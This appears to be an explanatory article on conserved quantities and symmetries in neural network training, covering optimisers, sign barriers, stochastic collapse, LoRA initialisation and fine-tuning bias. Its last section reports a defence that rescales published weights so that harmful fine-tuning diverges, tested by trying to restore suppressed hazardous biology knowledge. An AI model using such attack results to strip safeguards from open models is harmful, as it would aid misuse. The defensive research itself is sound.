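| Optimiser | Conserves u² − v² for tiny steps | Conserves the output-layer average | Respects rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without ordinary momentum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adam with one shared scaling factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muon, Shampoo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor | No | No | No |

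Respecting a symmetry is thus a weaker requirement than conserving the associated quantity, but it can still affect which solution training finds. Singh used nine optimisers to reconstruct a 40×40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. With each optimiser at its best learning rate, runs with optimisers that respect rotations had errors of at most 0.313, while runs with the others had errors of at least 0.337. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate scaling factors with a shared one, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.201.

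Further tests found exceptions to this division. Sign descent with momentum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough, and one version of Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes. Whether an optimiser preserves rotational symmetry is therefore only one of the things that determine its solution.

Singh also trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function but whose query and key weights differed by a rotation. Under gradient descent, each pair kept computing the same function up to rounding error. Adam separated them at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as it separated two copies that differed by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. Adam also broke the symmetry of low-rank adapters at the first step.

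### Drift measured during training

Kunin and colleagues ran an early large-scale test of the drift formulas in 2020. They trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, for 100 passes through a dataset of small photographs, with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 and several strengths of weight decay. They tracked the sums of the final layer's weights, the norms of normalised filters, and the differences in squared norm between neighbouring layers. All three followed the formulas almost perfectly. The sums oscillated as predicted when momentum was strong.

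The agreement is not entirely a forecast, because only the sums can be predicted from the starting weights and the training settings. The formulas for the norms and their differences also need the gradient sizes, which Kunin and colleagues had to measure during training.

In September 2026, Nguyen and Montúfar tested the attention laws in a small language model with six layers of six heads each. Two layers shared keys and values between pairs of heads. They trained the model from scratch on Shakespeare's text, one character at a time, for 20,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. They used no weight decay or gradient clipping.

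A quantity can look conserved only because the weights have barely moved. To control for this, Nguyen and Montúfar tracked sums alongside the conserved differences. For the queries and keys, they compared W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K with W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K, to which no conservation law applies, and they did the same for the values and outputs.

As the model learned to produce recognisable words and dialogue, the query-key differences drifted much less than the sums. So did the value-output differences in most layers, but in the second and third layers they drifted less than the sums only for the first 5,000 steps. One of these two layers shared keys and values and the other did not, so sharing alone cannot explain why conservation failed there. Even with the optimiser closest to gradient flow, a conservation law that holds well early in training may not hold for the whole run.

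### What to expect in a pretrained model

None of these experiments measured the imbalances of a large pretrained language model, but the drift formulas suggest that the imbalance from the random starting weights would be almost gone after 100,000 steps. At the pretraining settings used above, weight decay shrinks an imbalance by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 17,000 steps. Any imbalance the model had by then would mostly reflect how the optimiser and the data had changed the weights later in training.

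Fine-tuning is much shorter and uses smaller steps. At the fine-tuning settings, the same shrinkage would take 250,000 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps would leave most of the imbalance in place. That alone would not be evidence of a conservation law, because short fine-tuning may leave most other combinations of weights nearly unchanged too. The table uses the two-weight network to show the difference between a conserved quantity and one that barely changes because the run is short. It gives the changes after 1,000 steps from (2, 1) with η = 0.00002 and no weight decay.

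| Method | Change in the output u·v | Change in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −4.7% | −0.00004% |
| Sign descent | −3.0% | −1.3% |

A weight decay of 0.1 would remove another 0.4% of Q in either case. The relative change in the function is about 100,000 times the relative change in the imbalance under gradient descent, but only about twice as large under sign descent. To find out which case a fine-tuned model resembles, one would have to compare its imbalances with a control, such as the sums that Nguyen and Montúfar tracked.

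## Structures that gradient training cannot create or remove

Under gradient flow, a neuron's imbalance can permanently prevent training from reaching some functions. Take a single ReLU neuron, f(x) = a·ReLU(w·x), whose imbalance a² − w² starts at a positive value. Gradient flow keeps the imbalance constant, so a² can never fall below that value. Since a would have to pass through zero to change sign, its sign stays the same throughout training, whatever the data.

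### Weights that cannot change sign

The network a·ReLU(wx) computes 2·ReLU(x) both when (a, w) = (2, 1) and when (a, w) = (1, 2). Suppose a developer trains the network from each setting to output −1 for the input 1. ReLU's output is never negative, so a must become negative.

If training starts at (2, 1), where a² − w² = 3, both weights fall and w reaches zero first, when a is about 1.73. The neuron then outputs zero on every input, and training stops with a loss of ½. If training starts at (1, 2), where a² − w² = −3, the weight a reaches zero first and then becomes negative. Training ends at about (−0.55, 1.82), where the output is −1 as desired.

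The imbalance does not rule out the solution, because (−1.82, 0.55) also gives −1 and has an imbalance of 3, the same as (2, 1). But the curve a² − w² = 3 has two separate branches, one with positive a and one with negative a, and gradient flow cannot jump between them.

*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) proves a general version for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Gradient flow cannot change the sign of a neuron's outgoing weight if the square of that weight exceeds the sum of the squares of the neuron's incoming weights, bias included. With k of these "locked" neurons and at least two inputs, the weight settings that share the starting imbalances form 2ᵏ disconnected pieces, one for each combination of signs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the function the network computes, so pieces with the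 same number of positive signs contain the same functions, and the 1,024 pieces for ten locked neurons fall into 11 kinds.

If a neuron has only one input and no bias, the same constraint can prevent its incoming weight from changing sign. Starting from (1, 2), for example, w can never become negative, so the neuron can never learn to respond to negative inputs. A second input or a bias removes this restriction, because one incoming weight can then pass through zero while the other does not.

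To test the theorem, Nurisso and colleagues trained networks with two hidden neurons to compute −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. Both outgoing weights started positive. The network could not learn the task when both neurons were locked. When only one was locked, the other neuron's outgoing weight became negative and the network learned the task. They also trained classifiers with two to nine hidden neurons on a breast-cancer dataset, from 100 random starts for each combination of locked and unlocked neurons. The average test loss fell as the number of unlocked neurons rose, and it depended on that number rather than on their share of the layer.

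### Why other neurons usually remove the obstacle

A locked neuron is only a problem if no other neuron can produce the required output. If the copy that starts at (2, 1) also has a second neuron with initial weights (−0.1, 0.1), the first neuron still ends at zero output, but by then the second neuron's weights have grown to about (−0.17, 0.17). They keep growing until they reach (−1, 1), and the network outputs −1.

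Random starting weights usually provide neurons of both signs. If each outgoing weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all of them are positive is 25% with two neurons and about 0.1% with ten. Locked neurons are also uncommon in networks with many inputs. Nurisso and colleagues give a formula for the chance of at least one locked neuron under Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the random weights to the size of each layer. The chance is about 10% with ten inputs and ten hidden neurons, and below one in a trillion with 100 of each. With only two inputs and ten hidden neurons, it is about 60%.

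The barrier disappears when a neuron has several outgoing weights. With two, a₁ and a₂, gradient flow conserves a₁² + a₂² minus the sum of the squared incoming weights. Either outgoing weight can then pass through zero while the other keeps a₁² + a₂² large enough to conserve this quantity.

In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to ReLU networks of any depth and wiring. They found that a barrier requires a bottleneck, a neuron with only one incoming or one outgoing connection. Neurons that feed only into the bottleneck can also help to lock it. In a network with three hidden neurons, lowering the initial value of one earlier weight from √3 to 1 locked the last neuron's outgoing weight and made the target unreachable. In a fully connected network with several neurons in every hidden layer, bottlenecks occur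 only in a hidden layer next to a single input or a single output.

Finite step sizes and weight decay both weaken the barrier that keeps a from changing sign. In the example with one input, each step of gradient descent shrinks the imbalance a² − w² slightly without changing its sign, so a usually keeps its own sign. With more inputs, the imbalance can drift in either direction and eventually cross zero, after which a can change sign. In continuous time, weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially but never to zero, so a still cannot change sign, but its minimum magnitude keeps falling. At the pretraining settings used earlier, a minimum of 1 at the start falls to about 0.05 by the end, and a small disturbance might then carry a across zero. At the fine-tuning settings, the minimum falls by only 0.2%.

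Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, gives the same outcomes in the one-input example because it conserves |a| − |w|. From (2, 1) it stops at (1, 0), and from (1, 2) it reaches about (−0.62, 1.62). With a second input, |a| − |w| is no longer conserved, so the barrier does not extend to larger networks trained with sign descent.

### Sets of weights that training cannot leave

Discrete symmetries impose a stricter limit, which holds for steps of any size. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) proves it for reflections. Applying a reflection R to the weights twice restores them. The weight settings that R leaves unchanged form its mirror. For example, swapping u and v in the two-weight network is a reflection whose mirror is the line u = v.

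Suppose the loss has this symmetry, so that L(Rθ) = L(θ) for all weights θ. Differentiating both sides gives

R·∇L(Rθ) = ∇L(θ).

On the mirror, Rθ = θ, so R·∇L(θ) = ∇L(θ). Because R leaves the gradient unchanged, the gradient points along the mirror. The mirror is flat, like a line or a plane, so a gradient step of any length stays on it.

The same argument applies to each training example separately, so the randomness of small batches does not move the weights off the mirror. Momentum doesn't either, because it only adds up earlier gradients, which also pointed along the mirror. Ordinary weight decay moves the weights toward the origin, which is also on the mirror, so they stay on it.

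Suppose the two-weight network should output −1 for the input 1. Starting from (1, 1), gradient flow keeps u equal to v, so the product u·v can never be negative. The weights approach (0, 0), where the gradient is zero and the loss is ½. Starting from (1.01, 0.99), where the weights differ by only 0.02, training passes near the origin but ends at about (1.01, −0.99), which solves the task.

Larger networks have a mirror for every pair of neurons in the same layer. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. For example, if the earlier network a·tanh(w·x) + b·tanh(c·x) starts with a = b and w = c, it will always compute 2a·tanh(w·x), so it can never learn tanh(x) + tanh(3x). If only the incoming weights match, the neurons generally receive different gradients because their outgoing weights differ, so their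 incoming weights stop matching.

A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero also stays that way under gradient training. Its output is zero, so its outgoing weights receive no gradient, and because the outgoing weights are zero, no gradient reaches the incoming weights either. For tanh, this follows from the symmetry that flips the signs of all the neuron's weights. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that it holds for any activation that outputs zero when its input is zero, which includes ReLU, GELU and Swish.

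A low-rank adapter U·Vᵀ has the same problem if both factors are zero, because the gradient for each factor is a matrix multiplied by the other factor. Developers avoid this by starting one factor at zero and the other at random values. A partial version can still occur if, for example, a rank-2 adapter has columns u₁ = 2u₂ in one factor and v₁ = 2v₂ in the other, so that its actual rank is 1. Under gradient descent, u₁ and v₁ move twice as far as u₂ and v₂, and the rank stays at 1. Adam rescales each gradient separately, so it would move the columns by similar amounts, which breaks the 2:1 ratio and lets the adapter escape rank 1. However, Adam cannot separate two identical columns or neurons.

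Gradient flow on a smooth loss cannot enter a mirror from outside in finite time. On the mirror, the gradient points along it, so running the flow backwards from the point of entry would keep the weights on the mirror, which means they were never outside it. Nurisso and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient flow in ReLU networks likewise cannot fully disconnect a group of neurons, or reconnect one, in finite time. A group can be disconnected only if its starting imbalances add up to exactly zero, which almost never happens with random starting weights.

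*Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) proves that, for typical two-layer networks with smooth activations and one output, every set of weights that gradient flow cannot leave, whatever the data and the loss, comes from a symmetry. With two exponential neurons and one input, the only such set is the one where the neurons are identical. These networks therefore have no sign barriers either. It is not known whether the result extends to deeper networks.

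### How weight decay and noise pull weights toward a mirror

Gradient flow cannot reach a mirror, but practical training can bring the weights very close to one. Weight decay pulls the weights toward mirrors because the point halfway between a weight setting and its reflection lies on the mirror and is closer to the origin than either.

The two-weight network shows how strong this effect can be. Let the input be 1, the desired output y, and the weight-decay penalty ½λ(u² + v²). For a given product p = u·v, this penalty is at least λ·|p|, with equality when u and v have the same size. Training therefore minimises

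½(p − y)² + λ·|p|.

With λ = 0.1, the best product is 0.9 when y = 1, but exactly zero when y = 0.05. With a single weight p and the same weight decay, the best value for y = 0.05 would be about 0.045. When one weight is split into a product of two, weight decay can therefore erase a weak pattern instead of only shrinking it. Ziyin proves that for any mirror, strong enough weight decay moves all the minima onto the mirror, provided the curvature of the loss has a lower bound.

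When Ziyin trained the image-recognition network ResNet-18 with weight decay, neurons near the output formed groups with almost the same activity. Such groups were rare without weight decay. But weight decay is not always strong enough to change a network's structure. On the breast-cancer data, Nurisso and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary weight decay left all 20 hidden neurons connected, whereas a penalty designed to disconnect neurons removed about 18 of them.

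Noise from small batches can also pull weights toward a mirror, even when the average loss pushes them away. Close to a mirror, the gradient component perpendicular to it is proportional to the distance from it, so each step multiplies that distance by some factor. Suppose half the batches multiply it by 1.5 and the other half by 0.6. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many steps it almost certainly shrinks toward zero, even though the average factor, 1.05, is greater than 1.

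Chen and colleagues call this process stochastic collapse. They derive a condition for a single neuron with one input, approximating the training steps by a continuous random process. If the activation has slope 1 at zero and the labels have random noise of size ζ, zero weights attract nearby weights when

½·η·ζ² > |Σ xᵢyᵢ| / Σ xᵢ².

The right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, so it measures the strength of the pattern in the data. With ζ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, noise can suppress patterns with a slope below 0.05. At the fine-tuning rate of 0.00002, the threshold is 0.00001.

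Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in larger networks by training VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with GELU activations. In several layers, they found large groups of neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, while batch size had less consistent effects. They counted neurons as identical when their weights differed by less than about 10%, so this is evidence of weights near a mirror, not exactly on it. Neurons that differ slightly can still separate in later training.

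Collapse can help with the current task. In the same experiments, keeping the learning rate high for longer reduced the number of distinct neurons and improved test accuracy after the rate was lowered. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, argue that such collapse makes later tasks harder to learn. They trained several kinds of image-recognition network on 40 tasks in sequence. Depending on the architecture, the share of dead or duplicate neurons rose as training accuracy fell. This supports their explanation but does not show how much of the decline the duplicate neurons caused.

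### Ways out of the traps

Weights can leave a mirror only if an update breaks the symmetry. Joudaki and colleagues tested this by widening trained networks with exact copies of existing neurons. Neither stochastic gradient descent nor Adam separated the copies. In simple fully connected networks, adding random noise 1% the size of the gradient in a single step was enough to start separating them. Dropout also separated them, because it switches off random neurons at each step and so treats the copies differently. Vision transformers left the mirror after a small disturbance but stayed close to it.

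Another remedy is to make weight decay pull the weights toward a fixed random point near the origin instead of the origin itself (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024, *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*). This point almost never lies on a mirror, so the pull no longer keeps the weights on one. If the network has continuous rotation symmetries, the strength of the decay must also vary slightly from weight to weight. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang tested the basic method on a network for recognising handwritten digits in which some neurons started out identical. With ordinary training, networks with more identical neurons got stuck at a higher loss. With the modified weight decay, the number of identical neurons no longer affected the final loss.

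### How often these limits apply to large pretrained models

Sign barriers are unlikely to matter in a large language model. Each hidden neuron has thousands of outgoing weights, so it is not a bottleneck. Many models also use smooth or gated activations instead of ReLU. The two factors of a low-rank adapter typically have hundreds or thousands of entries per column, which lets any single entry change sign. Adam also does not conserve the imbalances that the barriers depend on.

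Exact traps, where neurons are identical or zero, should be rare because random starting weights don't produce them. Pretraining might bring some neurons close to these states, but the evidence for this comes from much smaller networks. Fine-tuning is less likely to do so because its steps are fewer and smaller.

Structures that gradient training cannot remove matter most when developers create them deliberately. If a developer deletes a neuron by setting all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, later gradient training cannot revive it without added noise or a similar disturbance. If the developer zeroes only the outgoing weights, the neuron still responds to inputs, so those weights can receive a gradient and grow back. Even if a neuron stays deleted, other neurons can take over its contribution to the model's behaviour during further training.

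## Why two copies of the same function can fine-tune differently

Large networks rarely have sign barriers, but even without one, the imbalance also influences how fast a network learns and which of its weights change. Zhao and colleagues (2022) related conserved quantities to training speed, and in the two-weight network the relation is exact.

### A formula for the speed of learning

A training step on one input also moves the output on other inputs, and the tangent kernel measures how strongly. For inputs x and x′, it multiplies the derivative of f(x) with respect to each weight by the matching derivative of f(x′), and adds up the results. For f(x) = u·v·x, the derivatives with respect to u and v are v·x and u·x, so

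K(x, x′) = (u² + v²)·x·x′.

When both inputs are 1, the kernel is u² + v². Because (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², it depends on the imbalance Q = u² − v² as follows:

K = √(Q² + 4(u·v)²).

The function determines u·v, and gradient flow keeps Q constant. If the desired output is y, the output p = u·v changes at the rate

dp/dt = −(p − y)·√(Q² + 4p²).

Anyone who knows the current output and the size of Q can therefore predict how the output will change, without knowing u and v separately. The table applies this to the doubling task, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

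| Start (u, v) | Kernel at the start | Kernel at the end | Final weights | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | (1.414, 1.414) | 0.275 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 100.07 | (10.0015, 0.19997) | 0.0069 |

The lopsided copy starts out learning about fifty times as fast as the balanced copy. But the balanced copy speeds up as its kernel grows, so the lopsided copy halves its error in a fortieth of the time rather than a fiftieth. Both weights grow by 41% in the balanced copy, while in the lopsided copy v doubles and u grows by 0.015%.

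A third copy that starts at (0.1, 10) has Q = −99.99 and the same kernel as the copy that starts at (10, 0.1). The outputs of these two copies stay identical throughout training, but in the third copy u doubles and v hardly changes.

Tuning the learning rate separately for each copy can remove much of the difference in speed. Gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness, which for this task equals the kernel at the minimum. That limit is 0.5 for the balanced copy and 0.02 for the lopsided one. Tuning the learning rate doesn't change which weight moves most.

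### Lazy and rich learning

Learning is lazy if it barely changes a network's internal features, and rich if it changes them substantially. These features are the derivatives that make up the kernel. In the copy that starts at (10, 0.1), the two derivatives for input 1 go from (0.1, 10) to about (0.2, 10), so learning is lazy. In the balanced copy, they go from (1, 1) to about (1.414, 1.414), which doubles the kernel, so learning is rich.

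By the kernel formula, the kind of learning depends on how large the output is relative to |Q|/2. While the output is much smaller, the kernel stays close to |Q|, and the error shrinks exponentially at a steady rate. Once the output is much larger, the kernel grows in proportion to the output. A balanced network with tiny weights therefore learns very slowly at first and then speeds up.

Calling the copy at (10, 0.1) "lazy" can be misleading, because the value of its hidden neuron, v·x, doubles. That change is small only compared with the much larger derivative of the output with respect to v.

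### One new example, three outcomes

With a single input, the kernel can only grow or shrink. With several inputs, the imbalance also affects what a network learns from an example. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the case of one linear hidden neuron, f(x) = a·(w·x), whose kernel is

K(x, x′) = a²·(x·x′) + (w·x)·(w·x′).

The first term applies equally to all input directions, while the second favours the direction the neuron already responds to. For a given function, the conserved imbalance Q = a² − ‖w‖² determines both a² and ‖w‖², and therefore the relative size of the two terms.

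Suppose we have three copies of the function f(x) = x₁, which takes inputs x₁ and x₂ but ignores x₂. We train each copy by gradient flow on a single new example, with input (1, 1) and desired output 3.

| Start (a, w) | Imbalance | Kernel for x₂ alone | Function after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, (0.1, 0) | 99.99 | 100 | 2.00·x₁ + 1.00·x₂ |
| 1, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2.27·x₁ + 0.73·x₂ |
| 0.1, (10, 0) | −99.99 | 0.01 | 3.00·x₁ + 0.00·x₂ |

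Before training, the three copies gave the same output for every input. After training, they all give 3 for the new example, but for the input (0, 1) they give 1.00, 0.73 and 0.00. Training spread the change equally across both input coordinates in the first copy, while in the last copy it mostly strengthened the existing response.

Kunin and colleagues call the first kind of start "upstream", because the earlier layer learns faster, and the last kind "downstream". They prove that when more than one solution fits the data, the imbalance controls a trade-off between reaching the solution with the smallest coefficients and keeping the original direction.

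If the training data determine the whole function, all three copies normally reach it eventually. The downstream copy quickly fits what it can by rescaling its current response, then slowly turns towards the correct direction at a speed proportional to 1/|Q|.

### Exact results for larger linear networks

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solutions to linear networks W₂·W₁·x with many hidden neurons and outputs. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, as many hidden neurons as the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs, and a conserved matrix of the form

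W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λ·I.

Every hidden neuron then has the same imbalance λ. The task consists of several independent patterns, each with a strength s. If λ is zero and the starting weights are small, the network learns the patterns one after another, strongest first, and its progress on each follows an S-shaped curve. If λ is very large, whether positive or negative, the network learns all the patterns at the same rate, |λ|.

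The imbalance also determines which layer stores the structure of the task. After training, a pattern of strength s has a squared strength in the first layer of

½·(√(λ² + 4s²) − λ).

For two patterns with strengths 2 and 1, the ratio of these numbers is 3.9 to 1 when λ = 10 and 2 to 1 when λ = 0. When λ = −10, the ratio is 1.03 to 1, so the two patterns are almost equally strong in the first layer, and almost all of the difference in their strengths comes from the second layer.

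Dominé and colleagues showed how this affects learning a new fact. They trained networks on the features of eight living things arranged in a family tree, and then added a new feature, "eats worms", for the goldfish alone. For this step, they trained only the weights from the hidden layer to the new output. Networks with a positive λ extended the feature to other fish and, more weakly, to more distant relatives, while networks with a strongly negative λ applied it only to the goldfish. All of the networks had learned the same original task, so no one could have predicted this difference from their outputs on it.

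In another experiment, Dominé and colleagues changed the imbalance λ after the first round of training, without changing the function, and then retrained the whole network. The new task was to add a known feature to another item, to reverse one pattern, or to double the strength of every pattern. Networks with λ = 0 learned slowest on all three. They almost stalled on the reversal task, because the reversed pattern has to pass through zero strength, where a perfectly balanced network has no gradient. Networks that kept their original λ performed about as well as those reset to the same value, as expected if the difference comes from the imbalance rather than some other trace of the earlier training.

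A large |λ| may help partly because it gives a larger kernel, which speeds up learning at any fixed learning rate. In these networks, retraining to convergence overwrites the earlier task regardless of λ, and the final amount of forgetting depends only on how similar the tasks are. The imbalance λ can affect the final function only when more than one function fits the new data equally well.

### Networks with ReLU

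In linear networks, a large imbalance usually makes learning lazy, at least at first. In ReLU networks, the direction of the imbalance matters more. A ReLU neuron's incoming weight vector w determines which inputs activate it, and training can change which inputs do so by rotating w. For a given error signal, w rotates at a speed proportional to |a|/‖w‖, where a is the outgoing weight. This ratio is 100 when |a| = 10 and ‖w‖ = 0.1, 1 when the neuron is balanced, and 0.01 when |a| = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 10.

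Upstream neurons can therefore change which inputs they respond to while their weights move only a short distance. This is called rich learning, and it can happen faster than it does from a balanced start. Downstream neurons keep responding to the same inputs for a long time and mainly change how much they contribute.

Kunin and colleagues tested the idea by making the first layer's starting weights smaller and, in networks without normalisation, the last layer's larger by the same factor. In image-recognition networks, this helped the first filters become edge detectors. On artificial data with a hierarchical structure, it reduced the number of examples needed. They also shrank the starting weights of the input layer in a small transformer learning modular arithmetic. That layer held under 6% of the network's weights, yet the change made the network generalise much sooner after memorising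 its training examples.

All of these networks started from random weights, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

### Which pretrained features fine-tuning reuses

Fine-tuning works well with little data because a model can reuse features from pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, studied this reuse in "diagonal" linear networks, which are essentially many two-weight networks side by side. Each input has its own hidden and output weights, and the network adds up the results. Each input also has a second path, whose result is subtracted, so that the input's overall coefficient can be positive or negative.

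They pretrain the network from tiny weights, reset the output weights to a small value, and then train on the new task. The hidden weights still carry a record of pretraining. If an input had the coefficient β_old, its squared hidden weight is now |β_old|. With the output weights reset to zero, the kernel for that input is

K = 2·√(β_old² + β_new²),

where β_new is its coefficient so far in the new task.

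At the start, β_new is zero and the kernel is 2·|β_old|. An input with an old coefficient of 1 therefore learns 100 times as fast as one with an old coefficient of 0.01, so fine-tuning favours the features that pretraining used most. If β_new outgrows β_old, the kernel starts to grow with β_new. Inputs with larger new coefficients then learn faster, which favours solutions with few features.

Lippl and Lindsey express the preferences for few features and for old features as penalties. Of the solutions that fit the new data, fine-tuning reaches the one with the smallest total penalty. An input's penalty is close to β_new²/|β_old| when the old coefficient is much larger than the new one, and roughly proportional to |β_new| when the old coefficient is much smaller. They prove an exact trade-off, in which a stronger preference for few features means a weaker preference for old ones. They call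 this a "conservation law", but it does not describe a quantity that stays constant during training.

Between the two extremes, fine-tuning selects a small subset of the old features. Lippl and Lindsey found that shrinking the weights after pretraining can bring a network into this range, because the kernel then changes more during fine-tuning. According to the formula, with an old coefficient of 1 and a new one of 0.1, the kernel rises by only 0.5%, but it rises about tenfold if the hidden weights are first made ten times smaller.

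In a ResNet-18 image-recognition network pretrained on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned to tell two others apart, shrinking the weights improved accuracy. It also made the network rely on fewer dimensions of its internal activity, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining. In a vision transformer, which already showed this pattern, both shrinking and enlarging the weights reduced accuracy. The best scale therefore depends on the architecture, and the theory for shallow networks doesn't predict it.

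*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) adds the imbalance to this analysis. Its measure of imbalance, the relative scale, runs from −1, when all the starting weight is in the output layer, to 1, when all of it is in the first layer. In diagonal networks, the relative scale has no effect on which solution pretraining finds. But gradient flow conserves it, so it affects how much of that solution the hidden weights carry into fine-tuning.

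If the starting weights are small overall, the squared hidden weight after pretraining is proportional to (1 + relative scale)·|β_old|. Starting with a relative scale of −0.99 therefore has the same effect on fine-tuning as starting with a relative scale of 0 and shrinking the hidden weights tenfold after pretraining. So two networks can finish pretraining with the same function but learn different functions from the same fine-tuning data.

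Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes:

| Conditions | Favours pretrained features | Favours few features |
|---|---|---|
| Relative scale near −1, output weights reset to almost zero | No | Yes |
| Relative scale near 1, small weights overall | Yes | No |
| Very large starting weights, or large reset output weights | No | No |
| Intermediate relative scale, small weights otherwise | Partly | Partly |

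No setting gives both preferences at full strength, and the best compromise depends on the task. In the calculations, pretraining used 10% of the inputs. Lowering the relative scale made generalisation worse when the new task needed all of these inputs, but helped when it needed only a tenth of them. It could also help when the task needed all of them if pretraining had been imperfect, because the network could then correct what it had learned.

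When the photograph experiment was repeated with 50 random choices of the two classes, making the early layers' starting weights smaller than usual improved fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, but the ordering of the different scales was not always consistent. ResNets also contain normalisation and other components that the theory leaves out, and the experiment did not control how many features the tasks shared.

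Applying these results to a language model requires knowing the imbalance at the end of pretraining, since weight decay and Adam will have removed most traces of the initial imbalance. The theory also assumes that developers reset the output weights before fine-tuning, but they usually keep them when fine-tuning a language model.

### Low-rank adapters

With a low-rank adapter, the developer chooses the imbalance directly. If the added product is B·A, where A has r rows and B has r columns, gradient flow conserves

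BᵀB − AAᵀ,

the same law that Nguyen and Montúfar give for any two linear layers. Developers usually start B at zero and A at small random values, as does the gradient-flow analysis in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026). The model's function is then unchanged at first, and the conserved matrix is −AAᵀ.

If A has d columns and its entries have variance σ², each row has a squared length of about d·σ². When r is much smaller than d, the rows are also nearly perpendicular. The conserved matrix is therefore close to −d·σ²·I, as Dominé and colleagues point out, so the starting scale of A corresponds to their λ.

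A rank-1 adapter shows the effect. A is a single row, B is a single column, and the size of the update is the product of their lengths. Suppose fine-tuning needs an update of size 0.1.

| Length of A at the start | Length of A at the end | Length of B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.324 | 0.308 |

With the larger start, A barely grows and most of the learning happens in B. The adapter at first responds to whichever input direction A started with, and this direction changes only slowly. With the smaller start, A more than triples in length, so the fine-tuning data determine most of its final value. But learning is also slower, because while B is close to zero, the update grows at a rate proportional to the squared length of A, which is 100 times smaller than with the larger start.

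*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) gives a related result for matrix factorisation with an adapter on each factor. If the adapters start aligned with the task, each tenfold reduction in their starting size lengthens the first phase of training by the same amount.

One could instead start A at zero and B at random values. The initial function would be the same, but the imbalance would have the opposite sign, and A would change first.

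These calculations assume gradient flow. Adam does not conserve BᵀB − AAᵀ, so the starting scale of A constrains the later weights less strictly. Dominé and colleagues did not test how this scale affects fine-tuning in practice and left that to future work.

Another approach is to design an optimiser for which the split between the factors doesn't matter. *ODELoRA* (2026) describes a method that moves A and B so that their product follows the path of full fine-tuning as closely as its rank allows. Many movements of A and B produce the same movement of the product, so the method adds a constraint that keeps the two factors balanced. In the two-weight network, the equivalent rule would move the product at the rate −(p − y), without the kernel factor, so the copies at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) would learn the doubling task at the same speed.

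### Making open weights hard to fine-tune

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model for harmful purposes. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by publishing different weights that compute the same function but make training fail.

The SpecDef method picks a few layers and finds the directions in which each layer's weight matrix stretches its input most. It multiplies the stretching in those directions by a large number α, then inserts an extra linear layer that divides by α in the same directions, so the function stays the same. The extra layer is necessary because the activation functions in most current models prevent an existing layer from compensating exactly. For a model with 20 billion weights, the procedure takes under 15 seconds for ten layers.

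The two-weight network shows why this disrupts training. With α = 10,000, the weights (1, 1) become (0.0001, 10,000). The network still returns its input unchanged, but its kernel is now 100 million. One step of gradient descent towards an output of 2, with a learning rate of 0.000001, takes the output from 1 to 101, and the next step takes it to about −9,800. Rosati and colleagues argue that in a large model, a learning rate small enough to avoid this would make the updates too small to have any effect.

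In their main tests, they changed the 25 largest stretching factors in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even with α at one billion, scores on standard benchmarks moved by at most about one percentage point. They then tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge that earlier training had suppressed in Llama-3.1-8B and, separately, to fine-tune the model on harmful responses. Each run stopped when the model scored above 0.6 on the harmful task or when training diverged, meaning that the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had doubled. The table gives averages over three runs at a learning rate of 0.000001.

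| α | Restoring biology knowledge | Training on harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.62 after 120 steps | 0.62 after 293 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.42 after 176 steps, some runs diverged | 0.67 after 33 steps, some runs diverged |
| 10,000 | 0.20 after 13 steps, all diverged | 0.62 after 13 steps, some diverged |
| 1,000,000 | 0.22 after 10 steps, all diverged | 0.04 after 10 steps, all diverged |

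Every run diverged in both tests at the highest setting, and also at four higher learning rates. By contrast, all ten earlier defences tested against relearning failed when the learning rate was varied.

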